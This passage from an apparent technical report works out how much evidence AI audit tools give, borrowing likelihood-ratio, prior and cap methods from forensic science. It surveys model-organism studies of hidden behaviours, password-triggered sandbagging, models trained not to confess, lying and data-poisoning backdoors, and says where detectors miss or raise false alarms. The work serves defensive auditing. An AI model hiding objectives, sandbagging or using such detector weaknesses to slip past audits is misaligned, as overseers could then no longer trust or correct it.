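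More recent work largely supports their recommendations. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated evaluations with 15 to 100 cases and recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate. Arawjo found bootstrap intervals overconfident in nearly every setting and strongly advises against them for fewer than 100 cases. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends Bayesian or nonparametric methods when data are sparse, but the bootstrap is nonparametric, so that advice is safe for only some of the methods it covers. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases, a cutoff based loosely on the simulations. The running example has 20 model organisms, which is just above that cutoff.

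Using the audit tool more often does not make up for a small validation set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives a confidence interval for evaluations in which a language model grades other models' answers. Researchers estimate the grader's error rates on a small set of answers with known grades, then use the grader on a much larger set. The interval includes the uncertainty from both sets, but as the larger set grows without limit, the interval's width comes to depend only on the small one. Likewise, running an audit tool on thousands of deployed systems of unknown status would not establish how often it flags clean systems.

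### A prior based on other examiners

An expert can also replace a standard prior with one based on similar cases. Morrison's 2022 paper does this for fingerprint examiners, who have been reluctant to use likelihood ratios. Morrison proposes that examiners keep giving their usual three verdicts and that a statistical model use each examiner's record on prints with known answers to convert each verdict into a Bayes factor.

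The demonstration uses 24 practising examiners from an earlier study. Each one compared 7 pairs of prints from the same finger and 5 pairs from different fingers, all chosen to be difficult. One examiner identified 5 of the 7 matching pairs and none of the 5 non-matching pairs. With the weighted prior described above, the Bayes factor for an identification by this examiner is:

((5 + 7/12) / (7 + 14/12)) / ((0 + 5/12) / (5 + 10/12)) = 0.684 / 0.0714 = 9.57

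To construct an informed prior for this examiner, Morrison first updated the weighted prior separately for each of the other 23, using that person's results. The average of their updated parameters became the prior for the examiner in question. For matching pairs, it is equivalent to 4.93 identifications and 3.24 other answers. For non-matching pairs, it is equivalent to 0.591 identifications and 5.24 other answers. Adding the examiner's own results gives (9.93/15.2) / (0.591/10.8), or 12.0. The informed prior changes the Bayes factor for each of this examiner's possible verdicts:

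| Verdict | Uninformative prior | Informed prior |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 9.57 | 12.0 |
| Inconclusive | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| Exclusion | 0.26 | 0.17 |

Across all 24 examiners, informed priors brought the values for each verdict closer together and, on average, made identifications and exclusions stronger evidence. But they raised the highest value for an identification only from 13, with the uninformative prior, to 13.2. The values for examiners with perfect records changed little because some of their colleagues had made mistakes. Morrison notes that with so few data, the values are probably not meaningful beyond one significant figure. By that standard, an investigator in the running example should write "about 40" rather than 36.

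Morrison averages the other examiners' results instead of adding them up, which greatly limits their influence. The informed prior has the same weight as about 8 matching and 6 non-matching pairs, slightly more than the examiner's own 7 and 5. The published parameters imply that the other 23 examiners made 100 identifications in 161 matching pairs and 4 in 115 non-matching pairs. Pooling these results as if every examiner had the same error rates would give a ratio of about 18. Averaging makes more allowance for the possibility that this examiner is unlike the others, although Morrison's method does not measure how much examiners differ.

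A more complex model can also make the result harder to check. *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (2019) estimates error rates for individual fingerprint examiners who each made about 100 comparisons. The examiner with the highest estimated rate of false identifications had made only one such error, while another who had made two received a much lower estimate. This reversal may be justified, but nobody could confirm it from the error counts alone.

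### A prior based on similar audit tools

The equivalent for an audit tool would be a prior based on tests of similar tools. Suppose five earlier tools were each tested on 20 model organisms and 40 clean controls, and on average flagged 16 of the 20 organisms. The tool in the running example flagged 18 of 20 organisms and none of 40 controls. With that record, Morrison's method would give a ratio of about 79 if the earlier tools had raised one false alarm in their 200 control tests, and about 26 if they had raised ten.

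*Don't Pass@k* (2025), which sets out a Bayesian method for evaluating language models, also allows researchers to reuse earlier evidence where justified. Morrison considers it reasonable to base a prior on other examiners' results under the same conditions, or on the same examiner's results under somewhat similar ones. Deciding whether conditions are similar enough takes expert judgement. Bowyer and colleagues, however, use flat priors throughout. They accept that an informative prior can narrow an interval, but warn that reliable information for one is usually unavailable and that an arbitrary choice introduces bias.

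The earlier audit tools would need to look for the same trait in a similar way, with similar access to the model. A classifier that reads internal states and an agent that interviews the model may raise false alarms for unrelated reasons, so the false-alarm rate of one is a poor guide to that of the other. The investigators should also have no reason, before seeing the results, to expect the new tool to raise more or fewer false alarms than the old ones. If its makers set a lower threshold for a flag to catch more misaligned models, the earlier rates would underestimate its false-alarm rate.

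The prior must also include tools that failed. Developers are more likely to publish a tool that raised no false alarms than one that flagged a tenth of its controls. A prior based only on published tools would therefore make the false-alarm rate look too low and the ratio too high. An investigator could reduce this problem by using tools whose developers had registered their tests in advance, or by obtaining results for every tool a laboratory tried. Without such records, the published successes of other tools are weak grounds for raising the ratio from 36 to 79.

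## How large a ratio can a validation set of a given size support?

An audit tool may have no recorded false alarms because it is excellent or because its makers tested it on too few clean models to see one. Some forensic scientists recommend a *cap*, a limit on the likelihood ratio that an expert may report, so that a small data set cannot produce an enormous ratio. The cap depends on the size or content of the validation set.

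*Consecutive prediction of adverse maternal outcomes of preeclampsia*, a study of a dangerous disorder of pregnancy, tabulates daily likelihood ratios for women whom a computer model placed at very high risk. The ratio was 174 on day 3, infinite on day 4 and 96 on day 5. It was infinite on day 4 because every woman in the group that day went on to have a serious complication, which does not show that the model was perfectly reliable.

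### Two limits on a flag

Suppose a tool has raised no false alarms on *n* clean controls. With a flat prior, the average false-alarm rate is 1/(*n* + 2), because the prior adds one flagged and one unflagged control. No tool can detect more than 100% of misaligned models, so the integrated likelihood ratio of a flag cannot exceed *n* + 2. With 40 controls, the limit is 42. The ratio in the running example is lower, at 36, because the tool missed two of the 20 model organisms.

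The 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate, which was 7.2% for 40 controls, gives a stricter limit. For *n* controls, it is the rate *p* that satisfies:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the bound is about 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Dividing a detection rate of 100% by 3/*n* gives a ratio of about *n*/3.

| Clean controls, no false alarms | Largest integrated ratio (*n* + 2) | Largest ratio using the 95% bound (about *n*/3) |
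|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 3 |
| 40 | 42 | 13 |
| 100 | 102 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 1,002 | 333 |
| 3,000 | 3,002 | 1,000 |

An expert who wants to report a ratio of 100 therefore needs at least 98 clean controls under the *n* + 2 limit and about 300 under the *n*/3 limit. For a ratio of 1,000, the expert needs at least 998 and about 3,000, respectively. These minimums assume a tool that catches every misaligned model. With the average detection rate of 86.4% from the running example, the integrated ratio requires 114 clean controls to reach 100 and 1,156 to reach 1,000.

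A single false alarm considerably increases the number of controls needed. To support a ratio of 100, the expert then needs 198 controls under the integrated method and about 470 under the 95% bound.

A tool's true ratio also has to be much higher than the ratio its makers hope to report. Suppose a tool catches every misaligned model and flags 0.5% of clean ones, so its true ratio is 200. It would have a 78% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a test on 300 clean controls, and its makers could not then report even a ratio of 100 under the stricter method. The tool would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 2,800 to have a 90% chance of raising no false alarms on 300 controls.

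Each limit depends on a choice, either of prior or of confidence level. With a Jeffreys prior, the largest integrated ratio is 2*n* + 2, or 82 for 40 controls. With a 99% bound instead of a 95% one, *n*/3 becomes roughly *n*/4.6. But all these limits grow in proportion to the number of clean controls, so a ratio ten times as large requires about ten times as many.

### Flags and clean results

The number of clean controls limits how strongly a flag can count against a system, and the number of model organisms limits how strongly a clean result, meaning no flag, can count in its favour. The ratio for a clean result is the probability that the tool misses a misaligned model, divided by the probability that it clears a clean one. The expert can estimate the first probability only by testing the tool on model organisms.

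Suppose the tool had flagged all 20 organisms instead of 18. With a flat prior, the average miss rate would be 1/22. The tool cleared all 40 controls, so the average probability of clearing a clean system is 41/42. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of about 1/21. The ratio can't fall below 1/22, however many clean controls the makers add.

The next table assumes that the tool makes no mistakes on any test model:

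| Model organisms | Clean controls | Ratio for a flag | Ratio for a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 1/21 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 3,820 | 1/22 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 42 | 1/1,954 |

Using a hundred times as many controls makes a flag almost a hundred times as strong but barely changes the strength of a clean result. Adding organisms mainly strengthens a clean result. A laboratory that wants to show that its systems are harmless should therefore focus on building organisms, while a regulator that expects to accuse someone needs controls. For a clean result to have a likelihood ratio of 1/100, the tool must catch all of about 98 organisms under the integrated method, or all of about 300 using the 95% bound.

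In the running example, the tool missed two organisms, so a clean result has an integrated ratio of only about 1/7. An investigator who began with even odds and got a clean result would still put the probability of a breach at 12%.

A cautious expert would report a ratio near the lower end of the plausible range for a flag, but near the upper end for a clean result, because a lower ratio is then the stronger claim. After 20 detections in 20 tests, flat priors put 90% of the probability for a clean result's ratio between about 1/400 and 1/7, so a cautious expert would report 1/7.

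The same mistake has arisen in DNA work. *Comments arising from WJ Thompson "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (2023) quotes a critic's complaint that an analyst had reported the lower bound of a ratio below 1, which risked overstating the evidence that the suspect was not a contributor. The group behind STRmix, the software used, replies that both bounds were available to the court and that no trial took place. It acknowledges that the software gave users only the lower bound and says it was considering whether to add the upper one. A rule for audit tools could avoid the problem by requiring them to report the end of the range nearest to 1.

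### Counting rules for rare DNA profiles

DNA experts have argued for years about what to report when a profile appears in no database. The problem is worst for the Y chromosome, which a man inherits from his father almost unchanged. Experts treat a Y-chromosome profile as a single trait, so they cannot estimate how common it is by multiplying the frequencies of its separate markers, as they do with ordinary DNA profiles. If nobody in the database has the profile, its observed frequency is zero.

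*Fundamental problem of forensic mathematics* (Brenner, 2010) proposes a counting rule. The expert adds the crime-scene profile to the database, which then contains *n* profiles. An innocent suspect has no connection to any of these profiles, so the suspect is no more likely to match the crime-scene profile than any other profile that appears once. The probability that an innocent suspect matches is therefore at most 1/*n*, and the likelihood ratio is at least *n*. For a database of 100 men, the rule gives 101. The formula from Taroni and colleagues gives the same answer in the limit where both parameters of its prior go to zero.

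A stricter practice, which Brenner calls the "FBI method", assigns the profile a minimum frequency of 3/*n*, which gives a ratio of *n*/3. Brenner objects that this illogically inverts the rule of three. A profile with a frequency above 3/*n* would go unseen in less than 5% of samples, but this doesn't imply a 95% probability that the frequency is below 3/*n*. Brenner thinks a very cautious expert should report *n* instead, which is simpler and is supported by an argument.

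In Brenner's rule, *n* is the minimum ratio, but other forensic scientists treat it as the maximum. *Calculating LRs for presence of body fluids from mRNA assay data* (2022) describes a statistical model that uses laboratory measurements of a stain to calculate how strongly they support the presence of a particular body fluid. It says that, on a very cautious view, the highest ratio the data support is roughly the number of independent data points collected under the rival proposition. The paper recommends capping the ratio and reporting only its order of magnitude. For its own data set, the caps were in the hundreds for evidence in favour of a fluid and one over a number in the hundreds for evidence against it.

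The methods disagree because they use different information. In Brenner's problem, the crime-scene profile is one of very many possible profiles, most rare. A statistical model of measurements must extrapolate to produce a ratio much larger than the size of its data set, and the extrapolation may be wrong. An audit tool that only flags or clears a system has two possible results, so a false flag is not one of thousands of equally rare outcomes. For such a tool, *n* is better understood as a rough ceiling on the ratio.

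### One more misleading result

In 2016 Vergeer and colleagues proposed a cap that does not require a prior distribution for the tool's rates. Morrison and Poh explain the method, which they call empirical lower and upper bounds, in *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence* (2018). It sets the cap at the point where one more misleading result would make a decision-maker worse off than ignoring the evidence.

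Imagine a decision-maker who would find a breach only on evidence with a ratio of at least *t*. That threshold reflects both the prior odds and the relative cost of the two possible errors, a wrongful finding and a missed breach. If the cost of missing every breach is 1, then on the same scale the cost of wrongly accusing every clean developer is *t*. When *t* is above 1, a decision-maker who ignores the tool never finds a breach, at a cost of 1. One who relies on the tool pays:

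miss rate + *t* × false-alarm rate

The method adds one misleading result to each group, which in the running example gives a miss rate of 3/21 and a false-alarm rate of 1/41. The tool is still worth using if 3/21 + *t*/41 is less than 1, which is true for *t* below about 35, so the upper bound on the ratio for a flag is about 35. For thresholds below 1, ignoring the tool means finding a breach every time, and a similar calculation gives a lower bound of about 1/7 for a clean result.

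These figures are almost the same as the integrated ratios of 36 and 1/7 with flat priors, because both methods add about one false alarm and one miss to the real results. But a reader can understand the bounds without accepting any view about prior distributions. Adding exactly one misleading result is still a convention. A more cautious institution could add two, which would lower the upper bound to about 17.

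The method takes into account both the number of controls and any misleading test results. Guo, Li and Tang (2026), in *A score based likelihood ratio framework for deepfake image identification*, applied it to a neural network that detects fake face images. They calibrated the system on several kinds of fake and on 6,367 real images from 199 videos. Their bounds were −2.36 and 1.99 on a logarithmic scale. If those are base-10 logarithms, as is usual in this field, the ratio could range only from about 1/230 to 98. A rule that capped the ratio at the number of real images would have allowed a ratio of more than 6,000. The upper bound is probably so much lower because the detector gave high scores to some real images and because many images came from the same video. On a separate test set, the likelihood ratio supported the wrong conclusion in 7 to 9% of cases.

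### Capping compared with other kinds of shrinkage

Morrison and Poh tested three ways of shrinking a ratio towards 1, including the empirical bounds, on methods that score each comparison. Their baseline uses no shrinkage and divides the height of one fitted bell curve by the height of another, as in Morrison's earlier illustration. The Bayesian version uses an uninformative prior. The empirical bounds replace any baseline ratio beyond a limit with the limit itself.

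The remaining method is logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a proposition from the score. To move its ratios towards 1, Morrison and Poh added invented data points that favoured neither proposition and together had the weight of five real ones.

They first simulated scores from two known bell curves, so that they could compare every result with the true ratio. With only 10 scores for each proposition, the baseline overstated the evidence about as often as it understated it, and by large amounts. The Bayesian ratios were closer to 1 on average, but many still overstated the evidence. The empirical bounds were the most conservative, perhaps too conservative, and the ratios from the modified logistic regression were nearly always closer to 1 than the true ones. With 100 scores for each, every method became more precise, and shrinking the ratios toward 1 made less difference.

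In these simulations the Bayesian method was the most accurate or close to it, and the empirical bounds usually did worst. But the simulated scores followed bell curves, as the baseline and the Bayesian method assume, and an auditor would not know whether a new tool's scores do.

A real case had even fewer data. The question was which of two sisters was speaking in a recording, and investigators had five recordings of each for comparison. For the disputed recording, the methods gave these ratios in favour of the younger sister:

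| Method | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Bell curves, no shrinkage | about 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Bayesian, uninformative prior | 2,439 |
| Empirical bounds | 5 |
| Logistic regression with invented data | 4.6 |

The recordings of the two sisters did not overlap on the measured feature, so a method without shrinkage could produce almost any ratio. The empirical bound was 5, the number of recordings of each sister. A ratio of two million million million from ten recordings is absurd, and Morrison and Poh think even some of the Bayesian ratios may be hard to justify. But 5 seems low if the feature really separates the sisters, and ten recordings are too few to show how well it does.

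They then used larger data sets of voices, faces and glass, and measured accuracy with the log likelihood ratio cost. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* gives the formula. When the first proposition is false, the penalty for a case is log₂(1 + ratio), so a misleading ratio of 10 adds a penalty of about 3.5 and a misleading ratio of 1,000 adds about 10. When that proposition is true, the penalty is log₂(1 + 1/ratio). The log likelihood ratio cost is the mean of the average penalties for the two groups. A method that always gives a ratio of 1 scores 1, and a lower score is better.

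| Method | Voices, system A | Voices, system B | Faces, system A | Faces, system B | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curves, no shrinkage | 0.410 | 0.357 | 0.220 | 0.167 | 0.391 |
| Bayesian, uninformative prior | 0.413 | 0.374 | 0.215 | 0.159 | 0.413 |
| Empirical bounds | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.206 | 0.143 | 0.389 |
| Logistic regression with invented data | 0.430 | 0.290 | 0.181 | 0.115 | 0.104 |
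| Logistic regression, no shrinkage | 0.413 | 0.261 | 0.169 | 0.104 | 0.021 |

The glass figures leave out comparisons whose scores were too small for the original software to record.

The empirical bounds barely changed the bell-curve results for voices and glass, and slightly improved them for faces. These tests used hundreds or thousands of comparisons, so the bounds were too far from 1 to affect most ratios. The choice between bell curves and logistic regression mattered far more, because most of these scores did not follow bell curves. Shrinkage made logistic regression less accurate on all five sets, most of all on glass, where the measured error rose fivefold.

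Morrison and Poh nevertheless prefer logistic regression with shrinkage in general. They point out that their accuracy measure gives no credit for avoiding overstatement, which may matter more in court than average accuracy. They also admit that the weight of five was arbitrary and, in hindsight, perhaps too high. They did not rerun the tests with a lower weight because they advise choosing the weight before looking at the data and not changing it afterwards. The same rule would suit audit tools, because an investigator who chose the cap after seeing the flag could pick one that gave the desired finding.

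### When the ratio can exceed the number of cases

Brenner rejects the claim that a ratio can be no larger than the size of the database, *n*, and argues that an expert can often report one well above it. The counting rule does not account for how likely the suspect is to match nobody in the database. If most men in the database have a profile that appears there only once, many other profiles must be missing from it, and a coincidental match with any particular one of those is improbable.

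Brenner's method uses κ (kappa), the share of profiles that appear exactly once in the database after the expert adds the crime-scene profile. The probability that the next man has a new profile is then also about κ, so an innocent suspect matches somebody in the database with probability 1 − κ. If he does, the probability that he matches one of the profiles seen only once is about κ. There are κ*n* of those, and he is equally likely to match any of them, so the probability that it is the one from the crime scene is 1/(κ*n*). Multiplying the three probabilities gives (1 − κ)/*n*, and the likelihood ratio is:

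*n* / (1 − κ)

One of Brenner's databases contains profiles from 1,272 white men, and 1,148 of those profiles appear only once. Adding the crime-scene profile brings *n* to 1,273 and κ to 90%. The likelihood ratio is then about 13,000, compared with 1,273 from the counting rule and 424 from the FBI method.

Brenner checked the formula on 27 simulated populations with different sizes, growth rates and mutation rates. The ratio it gave was close to accurate when the population was not growing and too low when the population was growing quickly. It overstated the evidence by up to about 30% when mutation was more than three times as fast as in the DNA tests then in use. Although the formula solves the problem of zero counts, it gives an infinite ratio in small databases where every profile is different, such as one with 106 Native American men, because κ is then 1.

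An auditor could use this approach only if the tool reported more than a flag. Suppose it named which of 50 possible hidden traits it had found, and its false alarms were spread evenly over all 50. A false alarm naming the prohibited trait would then be a fiftieth as probable as a false alarm of any kind, and the ratio could be 50 times as large. But a tool that has raised no false alarms provides no evidence of how they would be spread, and they might nearly all name the same trait. Brenner (2014) stresses that explicit modelling, for example of how evolution produced the present population, is especially important for Y-chromosome profiles, but auditors have no comparable theory of false alarms.

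A tool that gives scores may also support a larger ratio than one that only flags or clears. A system that scores far above every clean control is more suspicious than one just above the threshold, and a rule that gives both the same ratio discards that difference. Morrison and Poh criticize the empirical bounds for this, because they cap all larger ratios at the same value.

Extrapolating from scores is risky when there are few of them, though. Suppose the scores of clean controls average 0, those of model organisms average 6, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. A score of 6 then has a ratio of about 66 million. But if one clean system in 1,000 scores near 6 because of an unrelated oddity, as in the earlier example, the true ratio is at most about 1,000. Forty controls would probably include no such system. An expert could reasonably let a score raise the ratio somewhat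 above the cap, but would need many more controls to justify a figure in the millions.

Independent evidence can also support a ratio larger than *n*. DNA experts multiply the ratios of separate markers, and an auditor could do the same with two tools if their false alarms were unrelated. Two tools that each had the running example's results would have a combined ratio of about 1,300. But if both tools ran on the same 40 controls and neither raised a false alarm, the auditor cannot tell from those tests whether their false alarms tend to coincide. In those controls, a double false alarm occurred 0 times in 40, which by itself supports a ratio of no more than 42 with a flat prior. Reaching 1,300 depends on assuming that the tools fail for different reasons.

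### Counting the same uncertainty twice

An integrated likelihood ratio already allows for the size of the validation set. An expert who calculates 36 for the running example and then reduces it to 12 because there were only 40 controls has corrected for the small number of controls twice. Morrison and Poh oppose this practice, as Morrison did when proposing the compromise between the two camps.

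This objection is correct for the flat prior, where the *n* + 2 limit follows from the calculation and can never reduce the result. A cap lowers the ratio only when the expert chooses a prior that favours low false-alarm rates, such as the two that gave ratios of 347 and 121 in the running example. A cap of 42 would reduce both, in effect prohibiting experts from assuming less than about one false alarm beyond those observed.

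Whether that is a good rule depends on who does the calculation. A developer could choose a prior that makes a clean result count for more, or a prosecutor one that makes a flag count for more, and readers might not notice. A cap based on the counts is easy to check, but it would also discard evidence such as a good record from similar tools. When such evidence exists, it is better to let *n* include those tools' controls, with a reduced weight if the tools differ, so that the cap rises with the evidence behind the prior.

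### Strong evidence below the cap

A cap may also understate the strength of an excellent tool. Suppose a tool detects 90% of misaligned models and flags one clean model in 10,000, so its true ratio is 9,000. After testing on 40 clean controls with no false positives, a flag would have an integrated ratio of about 38, less than 1% of the true value.

An expert who knew only the test results could not do better, because much worse tools would also often test 40 controls without a false alarm. The objection is stronger when the expert has other reasons to think false alarms are rare, such as a detailed understanding of how the tool works. A cap does not account for those reasons unless someone turns them into tests.

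The losses also multiply when there are several pieces of evidence. Three independent findings with true ratios of 200 each have a combined ratio of eight million. If the expert caps each at 40, the combined ratio is 64,000, which is 125 times too low. An institution could reduce this loss by capping the combined ratio instead, but it would then need test data on the whole combination.

In a criminal court, understating the evidence usually protects the accused, and the law accepts some wrongful acquittals to avoid wrongful convictions. When the finding concerns an AI system already in use, understating the evidence may leave a dangerous system running. Testing the tool on more clean controls would raise a cap based on the size of the validation set, provided the new controls are not near copies of the old ones. This is therefore a better response to strong but poorly tested evidence than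 choosing a more generous formula. More controls would not raise a cap set because of doubts that the test models resemble real systems.

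## How many independent cases do existing validation sets contain?

The ratios calculated so far treat every model in a validation set as an independent case, so the 40 clean controls in the running example count as 40 separate chances for the audit tool to raise a false alarm. But if the tool's makers produced the controls by retraining one model 40 times in similar ways, the tool will probably respond to all of them alike. Forty clean verdicts might then provide little more information than one. Most of the sets published in 2025 and 2026 have this weakness, and several contain no clean controls at all.

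### What the sets contain

Anthropic's AuditBench covers the widest range of planted behaviours. It has 56 models, four for each of 14 behaviours, which include flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety and quietly favouring Russia's interests. To plant a behaviour, the developers trained a model on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then used one of two methods to train it not to confess. All 56 models start from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and play the same fictional assistant. Another set of versions is built on a smaller model, Qwen 3 14B.

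An AI agent audited each of the 56 models 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It ended every audit with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits using only ordinary conversation, and in 58% with the best tool, which gave the audited model many varied scraps of text to continue. These are detection rates of a kind, but they cannot give a likelihood ratio because the agent audited no clean models. It had to make ten guesses in every audit, so it would also have made ten about a harmless model.

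The auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025 used a single model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score AI answers during training. Three of the four teams found this hidden objective. The teams had different access but all audited the same model, so the result cannot show how often such teams would succeed on other models. The game included no benign models, so it did not measure how often teams raise false alarms on them.

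In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained two models to sandbag, which means to hide their true ability on a test, unless the prompt contained a password. It also trained three benign models with distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. It flagged one of the two sandbaggers and all three benign models. In a later phase, the second team could also train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

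With a flat prior for each rate, a flag from the first phase has an integrated likelihood ratio of (2/4) / (4/5), or about 0.6, so it is weak evidence of innocence. That figure is unreliable because the first team designed the benign models to look suspicious. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate detection rates from the ten models in their practice and final games.

Researchers usually measure test sets for lie detectors by the number of replies instead of the number of models. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) contains lies and honest replies from four language models. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) lists two behaviours that Kretschmar and colleagues trained into all four, which gives at least eight trained models. One behaviour is to assume that the user is of a certain sex and deny doing so when asked.

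Cooney and colleagues doubt that many trained models are really lying, since a model can learn to say something false as a reflex. They built 13 models that state a hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. These cover seven behaviours and are based on two closely related Qwen models. Three detectors that use a model's internal states or word probabilities had a balanced accuracy of 81 to 85% on lies requested by a prompt, but 50%, 52% and 65% on the 13 trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, so guessing scores 50%.

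*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains a small share of a model's parameters on examples of a behaviour, on the theory that a model that already has the behaviour will learn it faster. In the first experiment, each of the five organisms had its own matched control, and the method separated all five from their controls. The paper then compares seven AuditBench models with a single clean model, Qwen3-14B. If the method had flagged all seven and correctly cleared Qwen3-14B, the integrated ratio would be (8/9) / (1/3), or 2.7. With only one control, the ratio could not exceed 3 however many organisms the method flagged.

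The largest collection, in *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), has 61 organisms, plus 96 more trained on the outputs of other organisms (distillation). The 157 models cover only three quirks, all harmless, such as a preference for Italian food. To check for spurious results, Szablewski and colleagues mostly tested whether their tools appeared to find one quirk in models trained to have another.

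| Validation set | Organisms | Behaviours | Base models | Training recipes | Clean controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench, main version | 56 | 14 | 1 | 4 | none |
| Marks and colleagues' game | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Taylor and colleagues, final game | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Liars' Bench, trained models | at least 8 | at least 2 | 4 | 1 | honest replies |
| Cooney and colleagues | 13 | 7 | 2 | 1 | honest replies |
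| Kane and colleagues, matched pairs | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Kane and colleagues, AuditBench models | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Szablewski and colleagues | 157 | 3 | 2 | 7, plus distillation | other organisms |

### False alarms on replies and on models

Cooney and colleagues set the thresholds of the same three detectors to give a false-alarm rate of 1% per reply on a collection of ordinary chat text. If an auditor checked 100 replies from a clean model and each had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, there would be a 63% chance of at least one flag. The false-alarm rate per model therefore depends on how many flagged replies the auditor requires before reporting a model, and the auditor has to measure that rate on clean models.

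A threshold can also be set incorrectly if its makers count the wrong unit. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that detected at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens (words or parts of words) instead of first averaging the scores within each reply. After they corrected the error, the detection rate on one test set fell from 96% to 73.2%.

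*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate on 48 clean models, an unusually large number. The method looks for models that someone has corrupted by tampering with the training data for a particular task. Three runs with different random seeds flagged one, two and one of the clean models, a rate of 2% to 4% per run. But three of the four false alarms came from the same model, which used the word "record" in nearly every reply on one task. The method could not distinguish this harmless habit from planted content.

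### Why many prompts are not many models

What counts as an independent case depends on the claim being tested. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulate several kinds of audit. To test whether an auditor can judge if a reply is a lie, they use 100 to 3,000 queries to each of four language models. In another task, the auditor estimates how differently a model treats two groups of people. Each model has only one true value for that gap, no matter how many queries the auditor makes, so Goyal and colleagues train 1,650 small models. "This system has the prohibited trait" is also a claim about a whole model, so thousands of replies from one model organism count as a single case.

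The false-alarm rate can vary widely between models. Cooney and colleagues asked three models whether they had any of four AuditBench behaviours, none of which they had been trained to have, with 40 questions about each behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed in 31 of its 160 answers, or 19%, while one Qwen model did so once and another did so four times. An auditor who tested direct questioning only on the first Qwen model would put the false-alarm rate below 1%, and asking that model another 10,000 questions would not show that the rate is much higher for Llama.

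Models built from the same base usually share its peculiarities, because the extra training usually changes the base only slightly. A tool that gives wrong results on Llama 3.3 70B will probably give wrong results on many models built from it. Shared training data also makes models alike. The 48 clean models in *Localize-and-Detect* share a base and 1,000 training examples, and each has at most 50 additional examples. The method first picks three suspicious tasks for each model, and one task was among the three for 46 of the 48 models.

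Szablewski and colleagues measured the effect of the training recipe more directly. They trained one family of organisms three times on the same data in different orders, and their tools gave nearly the same scores each time. Three organisms that differ only in the order of their training data therefore count as little more than one independent case. Changing the recipe affected the scores far more, even though they had adjusted the models to show each quirk about equally often. One tool identified the quirk 41% of the time in ordinary organisms and 16% of the time in distilled ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also found that measures of an organism's realism correlate with how easily auditors can expose it.

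### Effective sample size

People who conduct surveys have the same problem when they question several members of one household, who tend to give similar answers. They calculate an *effective sample size*, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as the related ones:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

For clean controls, *n* is the total number of models, *m* is the number in each group, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the verdicts on two models in the same group. ρ is 0 if the models in a group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always receive the same verdict. For example, if a tool's overall false-alarm rate is 2% and ρ is 0.5, then after a false alarm on one control, the probability of a false alarm on another control in its group is 51%.

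The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average would change from one sample to the next. For *n* independent verdicts, this is the variance of one verdict divided by *n*. If each verdict has correlation ρ with the *m* − 1 others in its group, the variance of the average is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as large. Dividing *n* by that factor gives the number of independent verdicts whose average would have the same variance.

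Suppose the 40 controls in the running example come from eight base models, with five variants of each, and ρ is 0.5. The effective sample size is:

40 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 40 / 3 = 13.3

With a flat prior, the average false-alarm rate is then 1/(13.3 + 2), or 6.5%, compared with 2.4% for 40 independent controls. The average detection rate is still 86.4%, so the integrated likelihood ratio falls from 36 to 13. Other correlations give these results:

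| Correlation within groups (ρ) | Effective number of controls | Integrated ratio for a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 26 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 8.6 |

The model organisms are probably related as well. If they formed four groups of five with the same correlation, the 20 would count as about 7 independent cases. This would lower the likelihood ratio for a flag only from 13.2 to 12.4, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. It would matter more for a clean result, whose ratio would rise from about 1/7 to about 1/5 if the tool's makers allowed for both correlations.

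Adding more variants of the same eight base models would help very little. With ρ at 0.5, the effective number of controls could never exceed 8/0.5, or 16. To reach the equivalent of 40 independent controls with groups of five, the makers would need 24 base models and 120 controls. They could get the same result with 40 unrelated controls, if they could find that many.

### Estimating the correlation

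The formula is only an approximation here. It gives the exact variance of an average if the groups are equal in size and equally correlated, but the likelihood ratio in the running example depends on the probability of seeing no false alarms. If each group has its own false-alarm rate, drawn from a beta distribution with a mean of 5%, and ρ is 0.5, the tool would raise no false alarms on the 40 controls about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for 13.3 independent controls. A full calculation with this model and a flat prior for the overall rate gives a likelihood ratio of about 17, so the formula is a little too pessimistic.

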